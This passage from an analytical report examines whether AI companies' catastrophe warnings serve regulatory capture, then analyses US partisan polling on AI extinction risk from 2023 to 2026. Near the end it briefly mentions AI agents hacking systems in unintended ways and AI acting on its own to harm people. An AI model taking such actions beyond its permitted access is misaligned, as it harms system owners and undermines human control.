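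In a post that DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. He said instead that Hinton and Bengio were giving "ammunition" to the lobbyists, which in Andreessen's terms makes them Baptists. LeCun thought the real catastrophe would be a few corporations controlling AI, according to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*. Meta also had an interest in the outcome because its strategy relied on open models, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted.

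Two years later the charge came from the White House. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay based on a speech, that something "fiendishly complex" was happening inside AI systems that people could not fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary". Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

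Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei also rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. In September 2026, Vance expressed a milder version of the same suspicion when he said that the companies' requests for regulation looked like a Trojan horse.

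Gebru and Sacks both distrust the companies' requests, but they want very different policies. Sacks uses the charge to argue for fewer rules, especially from the states. Critics on the left who make the same charge mostly want strict rules that the companies have no part in writing. Hawley, a Republican, is closer to the left on this point, since he wants new liability laws and refuses to let AI executives help draft them.

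Sacks worries about rules that are too expensive for start-ups, while the left worries about rules that are too weak to restrain the largest companies. A law could have both faults if it demanded a lot of paperwork but still let dangerous models through.

People who oppose regulation also have interests. Lazzaro (2023) made a similar accusation against them in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, a month before Ng and LeCun spoke out.

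### A test in California

If the companies warn in order to get regulation, they should support specific bills as well as regulation in general. But a company that is sincerely afraid should support some bills too, so the content of the bills a company supports is better evidence of its motive than support alone. A company that wants to keep rivals out has little reason to support a law that exempts small developers, while a company worried about catastrophe might accept one, because the most dangerous models are likely to come from large developers.

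One such case was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies to ensure they could shut down their AI systems, to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, and to disclose a statement of compliance to the state's attorney general. Companies that failed could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The bill would have spared most small developers because it applied only to models above certain size and cost thresholds, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*.

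OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, while restating its support for federal regulation. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* quoted former employees who complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

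Anthropic had concerns about the bill but viewed it more favorably after lawmakers amended it. Fortune (2024) reported that the changes included dropping a proposed state body to oversee AI models. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic still worried about broad enforcement and extensive reporting requirements.

Many large technology companies, start-ups and venture capitalists opposed SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and asked Newsom to veto it (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024), and he later did.

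OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 weakens the claim that it wanted strict regulation, but doesn't refute it. The bill would have imposed costs on OpenAI without removing many competitors, so a company hoping for regulatory capture would also have opposed it. A simpler kind of self-interest explains the letter better. A company risks little by asking for federal regulation when Congress is unlikely to pass any, and the request gives it a reason to reject a state bill that may soon become law.

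Anthropic's behaviour fits Sacks's account less well. It gave qualified support to a bill that would have bound Anthropic and exempted many start-ups. It also worried about detailed reporting, a fixed cost that would hurt a small rival. But it supported the bill late and cautiously, so this is only modest evidence that its fears are sincere.

### One federal law or many state laws

Since then, much of the fight has been over pre-emption, in which Congress would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Two attempts in Congress to limit state laws failed in 2025 because of opposition in both parties, according to NOTUS.

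Fixed costs give start-ups a good reason to want pre-emption. If ten states each required a different $2 million test, the small company in the invented market would again face costs of $20 million and close. It could afford a single $2 million federal test. So Sacks's concern about the effect of state laws on start-ups is reasonable, whether or not his charge against Anthropic is right.

But the argument supports overriding state laws only if Congress replaces them, and Congress could override them and put very little in their place. NOTUS described the phrase "national regulatory framework" as an industry euphemism for blocking state AI laws. Politico reported in spring 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had each spent record amounts on lobbying in a single quarter, that some technology lobbyists would accept strong federal rules in exchange for a ban on state ones. This deal could appeal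 to a large company, which would face one set of obligations and have the money to influence them.

By July, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were moving towards similar positions in favour of regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that these companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

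Certification is much closer to the invented example than SB 1047 was, because every developer might have to pay for it before selling anything. It is also a sensible response to a real danger, which is why governments certify aircraft. The charge would be much easier to believe if the companies asked Congress to certify every model, without exempting weak ones that nobody thinks are dangerous.

### Where the political money went

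The companies' leaders and investors have also spent heavily on elections, on both sides, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million that year, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to HR NEWS (2026). The network supports Democrats through one affiliate and Republicans through another. It mainly wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules, according to Citation Needed. a16z has used the Baptists and bootleggers idea to explain its own political programme, saying that start-ups need someone to defend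 them against established companies.

A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge noted that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because the gift could free other donors' money for elections.

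By the end of the midterm campaign, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two networks spent the most on the race of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge counted $21.3 million spent for or against him, including about $8 million that Leading the Future spent to oppose him.

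These donations are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders want fear to produce strict laws. Brockman helped pay for a campaign against one of the few politicians who had written such a law. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that he and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle and that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Republican leaders mostly reject the warnings, so supporting the party's candidates seems unlikely to turn fear of extinction into regulation.

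Brockman was spending his own money, and he doesn't speak for everyone at OpenAI. NDTV Profit reported that he cancelled a further $25 million donation after many employees objected to what had happened to Bores. He might also favour strict federal rules and oppose only state ones. But a network that wanted strict federal rules would need to elect a majority that would pass them, and Leading the Future gave to many candidates who were in safe seats and had little record on AI. Its spokesman stressed that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", a threshold that makes it much easier to block a federal law than to pass one.

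Anthropic's money fits Sacks's charge better, because it supports a campaign for more regulation. Whether that regulation would protect Anthropic from competition depends on the policy. HR NEWS lists three of Public First's aims:

- Transparency requirements for frontier AI companies would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so they would do little to keep start-ups out.
- Export controls on advanced chips would hold back Chinese competitors at little direct cost to Anthropic. They would cost chipmakers much more.
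- Letting states keep their own laws would leave Anthropic with more rules to follow, but the fixed costs could hurt smaller companies more.

Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement, had also spent $1.9 million on the midterms by late June, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). So you can't tell from a company's political spending whether it warns about catastrophe.

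The donors may not get the policies they paid for, either. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI regulations its funders oppose.

### What a motive does to a warning

A company's interest in being believed makes its warning weaker evidence, and the size of the discount depends on how likely the company would have been to warn anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. An executive would warn with 90% probability if the danger were real, and with 60% probability if it were not, because warnings are useful to the company. After hearing the warning, the voter should put the chance at

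$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 14\%$$

Now suppose the warning comes from a scientist with nothing to sell, who would give a false alarm only 20% of the time. The same calculation gives 33%. Learning that a speaker has a financial motive should therefore move the voter's estimate back towards the original 10%, but not below it, because the motive doesn't affect what the technology can do.

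The charge applies much less to Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies, than to Altman. Andreessen answers that people without shares in AI companies have other rewards, including salaries, grants and the glory of having built something terrible. These could lead someone to exaggerate, but they wouldn't explain a wish to shut out start-ups. He also mentions that some of the people most afraid of AI say they have studied it for decades. If so, they started long before there was a profitable industry to protect.

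A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. Anthropic decided to delay its next model and OpenAI cancelled a release, and neither decision put a new burden on competitors. Regulatory capture can't explain these decisions, although a company might also delay a product to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment.

### The proposals and firms the charge fits best

Apart from universal certification and limits on open models, the charge best fits the executives' request for an antitrust exemption, which Hawley refused. Amodei wants AI companies to coordinate on slowing down. Agreements between competitors to hold back their products generally raise antitrust concerns, because the companies can save money at their customers' expense. An exemption would come close to creating the government-protected cartel that Andreessen described. But a company that fears catastrophe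 would have a good reason to ask for an exemption, because its rivals might overtake it if it slowed down alone.

The charge doesn't fit most of the bills in Congress well. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would cover only systems trained with a very large amount of computing, which leaves out most small developers. The ban that Sanders and Casar want would stop the largest companies from building superintelligence. The White House accord could fit the charge if Congress turned it into law without exempting small companies. An outside auditor and a special board committee would be minor expenses for Google but could ruin a company with 20 employees.

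The charge is most plausible against Anthropic, because it has spent money to support regulation and backed a specific bill. Even so, SB 1047 would have been a poor way to exclude small rivals. OpenAI's record better supports a different complaint, that it calls for regulation but resists specific proposals. That gives politicians a reason to hold OpenAI to its word, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI made up the danger.

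## What Democrats and Republicans believed from 2023 to 2025

In polls from 2023 to 2025, the first years after the extinction statement, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to worry that AI could end humanity. Republicans were at first more negative about AI in general, but Democrats had caught up by 2025. By autumn 2026, many politicians had taken sides on the warnings. These polls are a baseline for measuring later changes, not evidence of current opinion.

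### The first polls on extinction

The longest polling series comes from YouGov. On 3 April 2023, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). In total, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), while 17% were not concerned at all.

An informal comparison at the time found no meaningful difference between the parties. The poll's large sample makes that result more informative. YouGov weighted its follow-up poll later that month to be 33% Democratic and 28% Republican. If the larger sample had a similar mix, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be only about 2 points, so a 5-point gap would have been easy to see. Concern differed far more by age. In the follow-up poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity,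 twice the share among people aged 65 or over.

Between 1 and 5 June 2023, within a week of the Center for AI Safety's statement, YouGov asked 2,000 adult citizens whether they agreed with the statement's exact words. In the results, published as *Views on AI* (2023), 55% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, including 26% of each party who agreed strongly. In each party, 21% disagreed.

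Agreeing with the sentence expresses a policy preference, so these results don't show that half of each party thought extinction likely. Many people also had little information on which to base an answer. In the sample, 27% were not sure whether they agreed, and in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023), a survey of 11,201 adults that summer, only 33% had heard or read a lot about AI.

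The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a third poll, for which YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023. The institute's press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reported that 76% thought AI "could eventually" threaten humanity's existence. The share was 78% among Republicans and 75% among Democrats.

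The 76% figure calls for caution. The institute said in the same release that it wanted to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and it gave two different figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. It is also easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen, as with "could potentially" in Quinnipiac's question. These problems matter less for the gap between the parties, since a leading question would probably push Democrats and Republicans in the same direction.

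The institute also found 70% agreement with the extinction sentence, 15 points more than YouGov had found among adult citizens six weeks earlier. A small part of the difference may be because the institute surveyed only voters. In the June poll, 61% of people who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 agreed with the sentence, as did 56% of Trump voters. How the polls treated undecided people could explain more. Among those in the June poll who gave an opinion, 75% agreed (55/73), so a poll that discouraged people from answering "not sure" could easily reach 70%.

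### What Republicans disliked about AI in 2023

The parties differed on other questions in the June 2023 poll. YouGov found that 63% of Republicans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, compared with 53% of Democrats. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2020, 70% supported a pause. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to call AI's effect on society negative, by 40% to 29%.

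The same people answered these questions and the one about extinction, so differences between samples can't explain why the party gap was 10 or 11 points on two of the questions and 1 point on the third. The most likely explanation is that many Republicans disliked AI for reasons that had little to do with extinction, and that those reasons also made them favor a pause.

In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, by contrast, support for a pause on AI research did not vary with political identity. The survey used a different online pool and different question wording, and either might explain the difference. Neither survey suggests that Democrats favored a pause more than Republicans did in 2023.

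AI Impacts, a research project, reviewed American polls up to September 2023 and found that Democrats were more optimistic about AI than Republicans. Optimism was also associated with being young, male and college-educated. AI Impacts described support for regulation as similar in the two parties.

Whether the parties differ on regulation may depend on what kind a pollster describes. Rethink Priorities estimated that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favour a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. It suggested that people might have pictured a pause as something researchers would impose on themselves, without government involvement. In polling by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, voters favoured a federal agency for AI by more than three to one overall, but Republicans did so by only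 two to one. So in 2023 a Republican could be as worried about extinction as a Democrat and more willing to pause AI, but less comfortable with a new federal agency.

### The fall in concern and the rise in 2025

Concern about extinction declined over the following year and a half. In November 2023, YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults and found 43% very or somewhat concerned. This was 3 points lower than in April, a drop hardly larger than sampling error. The decline was clearer in YouGov's survey of 1,110 adult citizens that ended on 3 December 2024, which found 36% concerned, the lowest share in the series. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned.

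The figure was 37% in March 2025, which YouGov described as little changed. By the end of June it had risen to 43%, according to YouGov (2025), which surveyed 1,112 adult citizens. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin of error on the change is about 5.7 points, slightly less than the 6-point rise.

The best evidence on party from this part of the series is YouGov's survey of 1,132 adult citizens from 5 to 7 March 2025. It found that 38% of Democrats, 38% of independents and 35% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race. The gap was even smaller by 2024 vote, with 40% of Kamala Harris's voters and 38% of Donald Trump's concerned.

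Concern fell much more among adults under 30 than it probably did in either party. In the follow-up poll of April 2023, 60% of them were concerned, compared with 27% in March 2025. If they make up about a fifth of adult citizens, this drop accounts for 6 or 7 points of the 9-point fall in the national figure. The samples of young people are small, but a 33-point drop is too large to be sampling error.

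YouGov's article on the June 2025 rise gives no figures by party, but concern probably rose among independents, Republicans or both, and not just among Democrats. Democrats made up 31% of YouGov's weighted sample. For Democrats alone to have raised the national figure by 6 points, their level of concern would have had to rise by about 19 points (6/0.31), from 38% to 57%, in under four months, which is possible but less likely.

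### Pew's broader question

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked a more general question, whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It randomises the order of the first two answers so that neither benefits from coming first. Unlike YouGov, Pew uses a probability panel, and its results are easier to find than YouGov's party tables.

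In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the parties had converged. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults that month and found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023.

YouGov's question about AI's effect on society shows a similar convergence. The share of Democrats who gave a negative answer rose from 29% in June 2023 to 41% in March 2025 and 43% in a poll of 1,122 adult citizens from 8 to 11 August 2025. The Republican share was 40%, then 39%, then 45%. During this period, YouGov changed the question from the effects AI has to the effects it will have. It asked about both in late 2024, when 28% said the effect so far had been negative and 34% expected a negative one. The new wording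 might explain about 6 points of the Democrats' increase, but not all 14.

Neither series measures belief in catastrophe. Pew asks about daily life, which most people would not take to include extinction. It also asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also fears that it will kill everyone might well say they are equally concerned and excited, as 45% of Pew's respondents did in 2021, according to AI Impacts. Someone who thinks extinction is nonsense but hates deepfakes would say they are more concerned than excited.

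In YouGov's March 2025 poll, far more adults were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (58%) or AI replacing jobs (48%) than about AI ending the human race (14%). Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI reinforcing society's biases (44% to 30%) and worsening mental health problems (41% to 28%), but not about AI ending the human race (12% to 14%). So the growth of Democratic concern in Pew's series could have come entirely from harms like bias, with no change in how many Democrats feared extinction.

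### Which gaps exceed sampling error

The table gives the party gap in each result, which is positive when the Democratic figure is higher.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Margin on the gap | Exceeds margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | YouGov, June 2023 | 55% | 54% | +1 | ±7 | No |
| AI could eventually threaten human existence | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2023 | 75% | 78% | −3 | ±7 | No |
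| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March 2025 | 38% | 35% | +3 | ±10 | No |
| Not at all concerned that it will | YouGov, March 2025 | 16% | 29% | −13 | ±8 | Yes |
| Robots or AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 12% | 18% | −6 | ±7 | No |
| Supports a six-month pause | YouGov, June 2023 | 53% | 63% | −10 | ±7 | Yes |
| AI's effect on society is negative | YouGov, June 2023 | 29% | 40% | −11 | ±6 | Yes |
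| AI's effect on society will be negative | YouGov, March 2025 | 41% | 39% | +2 | ±10 | No |
| AI's effect on society will be negative | YouGov, August 2025 | 43% | 45% | −2 | ±10 | No |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 | ±4 | No |

The margins use the formula for a party gap, widened to allow for weighting. YouGov publishes the standard deviation of its weights, $s$, and when the weights average one, the design effect is roughly $1 + s^2$. In March 2025 $s$ was 0.921, which widens the margins by about 36%. The margins for the other two pollsters are rougher because they rest on assumed figures. Those figures are 350 voters from each party for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, and 2,500 adults from each party and a design effect of 1.6 for Pew.

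Three gaps between the parties exceed their margins of error. Two concern the pause and AI's general effect on society in 2023, when Republicans were more negative than Democrats. The third concerns extinction, which worried Republicans less. In March 2025, 29% of Republicans were not concerned at all about AI ending the human race, compared with 16% of Democrats. Democrats who were not worried tended to answer "not very concerned" instead.

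Adding the "very" and "somewhat" answers together hides that difference and makes the parties look alike. A gap this large relative to its margin of error would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000, which is still convincing after allowing for the five answers one could have compared. A year and a half before Trump called the danger a hoax, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to be worried and much more likely to dismiss the idea completely.

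In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Republicans chose robots or AI slightly more often than Democrats did. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and Democrats were also much more likely to choose a pandemic, which would have left many of them little room for AI. Because the question measures how AI ranks against other dangers, a Democrat could consider AI more dangerous than a Republican does and still leave it out.

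The parties may have differed even where the gap between them is within its margin. The March 2025 poll, for example, is compatible with anything from a Democratic lead of 12 points on concern about extinction to a Republican lead of 6. Averaging the first three results in the table, which compare the parties most directly on the extinction warning, gives a gap of about zero with a margin of about 4 points when the more precise polls get more weight. This assumes that the true gap was the same on all three questions, which is doubtful because they measure different things and span almost two years. Still, a consistent lead of 10 points for either party would almost certainly have shown up.

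The evidence is thinnest for late 2025. The last comparison cited here that directly measures each party's concern about extinction is from March 2025, before the national figure rose. In a 2026 survey, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans worried that some technology would end humanity. In March 2025, concern about extinction was 3 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. That might have been the start of the later gap, but a difference that small could just as easily have been noise.

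## The gap between the parties in 2026

By September 2026, liberals were much more worried than conservatives that AI would end humanity. YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about it, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. The gap opened almost entirely because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern barely changed.

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a 19-point rise. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the rise would be about 11 points after allowing for weighting. The gap between the parties is probably smaller than 17 points, because a comparison by ideology leaves out moderates.

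### From ideology to party

A rough calculation suggests how much smaller the party gap might be. Suppose half of Democrats are liberals, 70% of Republicans are conservatives, and 45% of the remaining people in each party are concerned. Then 0.5 × 61 + 0.5 × 45 = 53% of Democrats and 0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 45 ≈ 44% of Republicans are concerned, a gap of 9 points. If 55% of the other Democrats and 40% of the other Republicans were concerned, the gap would be about 15 points. These proportions are assumptions, but they show that the party gap depends heavily on how concerned moderates are.

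Earlier in the year, YouGov found a party gap of 9 points on a slightly different question. From 18 February to 1 March 2026, it asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is probably real.

The gap may not be entirely about AI. A respondent could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, and the parties disagree about who can be trusted with them. In the same survey, 77% of Republicans but only 47% of Democrats trusted the military at least somewhat to use technology responsibly. The figures for the U.S. government were 50% and 29%. A Democrat who feared what the Trump administration might do with its weapons could have answered "very concerned" without thinking about AI.

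### General unease about AI

On AI in daily life, both parties have moved. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reported that in June, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about its growing use. Pew counts leaners with the parties. The party gap in each year of its series was:

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
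|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Concern jumped by about the same amount in both parties between 2022 and 2023, so the gap barely changed. Since then, Democrats have become 10 points more concerned and Republicans 10 points less, so the gap has moved by 20 points. YouGov's comparison also found a 20-point change, but nearly all of that change came from the left.

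In Pew Research Center's series, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among other members of either party, so these two groups account for most of the change in the series. If liberals are about half of Democrats, their 18-point rise accounts for 9 points of the party's 10-point rise. If conservatives are 70% of Republicans, their fall accounts for almost all of the Republican change.

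Conservatives have become more comfortable with AI in general since 2023 without becoming noticeably less worried that it will end humanity. The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026, while the share who were equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%. Among liberals, general concern and concern about extinction rose by nearly the same amount, so either one could be increasing the other, or something else could be increasing both.

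Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026 the Republican share was 68% and the Democratic share 75%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a smaller gap when it asked about AI's overall effect on the country over the next 10 years. In its survey of 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected the effect to be negative. The margin of error on that 5-point gap is about 7 points, so the survey alone can't establish that the parties differed. The gap was much wider on regulation, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little.

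In Annenberg's survey, 1,241 of the respondents had already answered the same questions in February and March. Over four months, the gap between the parties went from 7 points to 5 on AI's overall effect and from 24 to 22 on regulation. Interviewing the same people twice removes much of the noise of drawing a new sample, so the parties probably did not move far apart on these questions in the first half of the year.

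### Destruction, seriousness and extinction

The polls from September and October came after the attack on Hugging Face, and most of them came after Trump called the danger a hoax. Public First surveyed people for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just as Trump was making that claim, and compared Kamala Harris's 2024 voters with his.

News outlets give slightly different figures for this result. In Blaze Media's breakdown, the shares who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity add up to 72% on the left and 61% on the right. Interfax, a Russian news agency, gave 70% and 61%. A Turkish report, Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, gave 70% and 60%, but mistakenly described these as the shares who called the risk moderate. Rounding could account for the difference on the right, but hardly for the 2-point difference on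 the left, since adding three rounded percentages produces an error of at most 1.5 points. The gap between left and right is 9 to 11 points, depending on the outlet.

That is nearly the reverse of a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 70% of Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Biden's were worried about AI, according to The Messenger. The 2023 question was about a threat to humanity, which is vaguer than destruction.

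Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* nevertheless described the Politico poll as showing "little difference between Republicans and Democrats". That is fair for the most extreme answer, since 17% on each side said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The shares who saw a moderate risk were also close, at 29% on the left and 27% on the right. Most of the gap comes from those who saw a significant risk, at 26% on the left and 17% on the right.

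The poll found the left and right tied at "almost certain", which is odd because 43% of the left saw at least a significant risk, compared with 34% of the right. If belief in the danger follows a bell curve in each group, and the left's curve is simply shifted towards more danger, a shift large enough to produce that gap should also produce a gap of about 6 points at "almost certain", roughly 20% to 14%.

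Chance could explain part of this, since the margin of error on the gap is probably about 5 points. Some people who chose "almost certain" may also not have been estimating a risk from AI. A few may have clicked the first answer to finish the online survey quickly, and others may expect the world to end anyway for religious reasons. Careless answers would add about the same number of people to each party and hide a difference among people who had thought about the question. So the tie is weak evidence that firm believers in the extinction warning are equally common in both parties.

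A few days later, from 18 to 21 September, The Economist and YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. The 24-point gap between the parties is more than twice that in the Politico poll.

"Risks" can mean more than extinction, and the parties differ most on risks that have nothing to do with it. In YouGov's survey on technology earlier in the year, Democrats were 36 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about its effect on the environment (75% to 39%) and 26 points more likely to be concerned about economic inequality (70% to 44%). Another September poll, by the Associated Press, found that about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's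 effect on the environment, Common Dreams reported. The 24-point gap may therefore reflect these concerns more than any fear of extinction.

The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos is the best single measure of the party gap on extinction, because it used a probability panel, asked specifically about extinction, and broke down the results by party. The Pulse of NH reported that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction because of the growth of AI. The 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is well beyond sampling error, since its margin of error would be about 10 points even with only 300 people from each party.

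The poll's respondents also rated other dangers on the same scale. The gap on extinction was about half the 30-point gap on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk. It was slightly larger than the 13-point gap on people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (68% to 55%). Extinction has become a partisan question, but much less so than inequality, on which the parties disagreed long before ChatGPT.

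In this poll and The Economist's, independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. They were 6 points below Democrats and 10 above Republicans on extinction, and 8 below and 16 above on seriousness. This fits YouGov's finding that conservatives' concern did not change while liberals became more worried. It suggests that Republicans were the unusual group in autumn 2026, because their concern did not rise with everyone else's.

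Differences between the September and October polls could easily explain the 10-point drop on the Republican side without anyone having changed their mind. In September's Politico poll, 34% of Trump voters saw at least a significant risk, and a month later 24% of Republicans saw a high one. The figures on the Democratic side were 43% and 40%. "Significant" is a lower bar than "high", and Trump's voters include many independents, who are more worried than Republicans. The two polls also recruited people differently.

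### Speed and human control

The parties are also far apart on the speed of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll from the weeks before the midterms, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Overall, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

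In the same poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

These results are compatible because people can say that human control is important without giving anything up. Even Trump, who opposes a slowdown, signed an accord that includes a request for companies to make sure their models do not hack systems in unintended ways. A person could also value control highly while thinking there is no danger of losing it. Calling development too fast is closer to asking for a slowdown, and Republicans care more about what a slowdown would put at risk. In the AP-NORC poll, they were more likely than Democrats to say that economic growth and competition with countries like China were highly important.

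The agreement on human control is a policy preference, so it is weak evidence of how many people in each party find the loss-of-control warning credible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll published on 18 September, comes closer to measuring that. It reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

In the ABC News poll, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. More than twice as many Republicans saw a high risk of hacking as saw a high risk of extinction. Hacking is easier to believe in than extinction, and OpenAI's agents had already provided an example. Some respondents were presumably thinking of criminals using AI to break into banks, which is misuse rather than loss of control. Still, for advocates who want to cite a danger that most Republicans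 already consider likely, an AI system breaking into other people's computers is a much better choice than extinction.

### Why the gap varies from poll to poll

The table lists the main results in order, along with an additional one from July, when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" because 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considered it at least somewhat risky for society.

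| Answer | Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC, autumn | about 75% | about 50% | about +25 |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" | The Economist and YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov, September | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | +17 |
| "High risk" of human extinction | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | 40% | 24% | +16 |
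| AI is bad for society | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | 63% | 47% | +16 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico and Public First, September | 70–72% (Harris voters) | 60–61% (Trump voters) | +9 to +11 |
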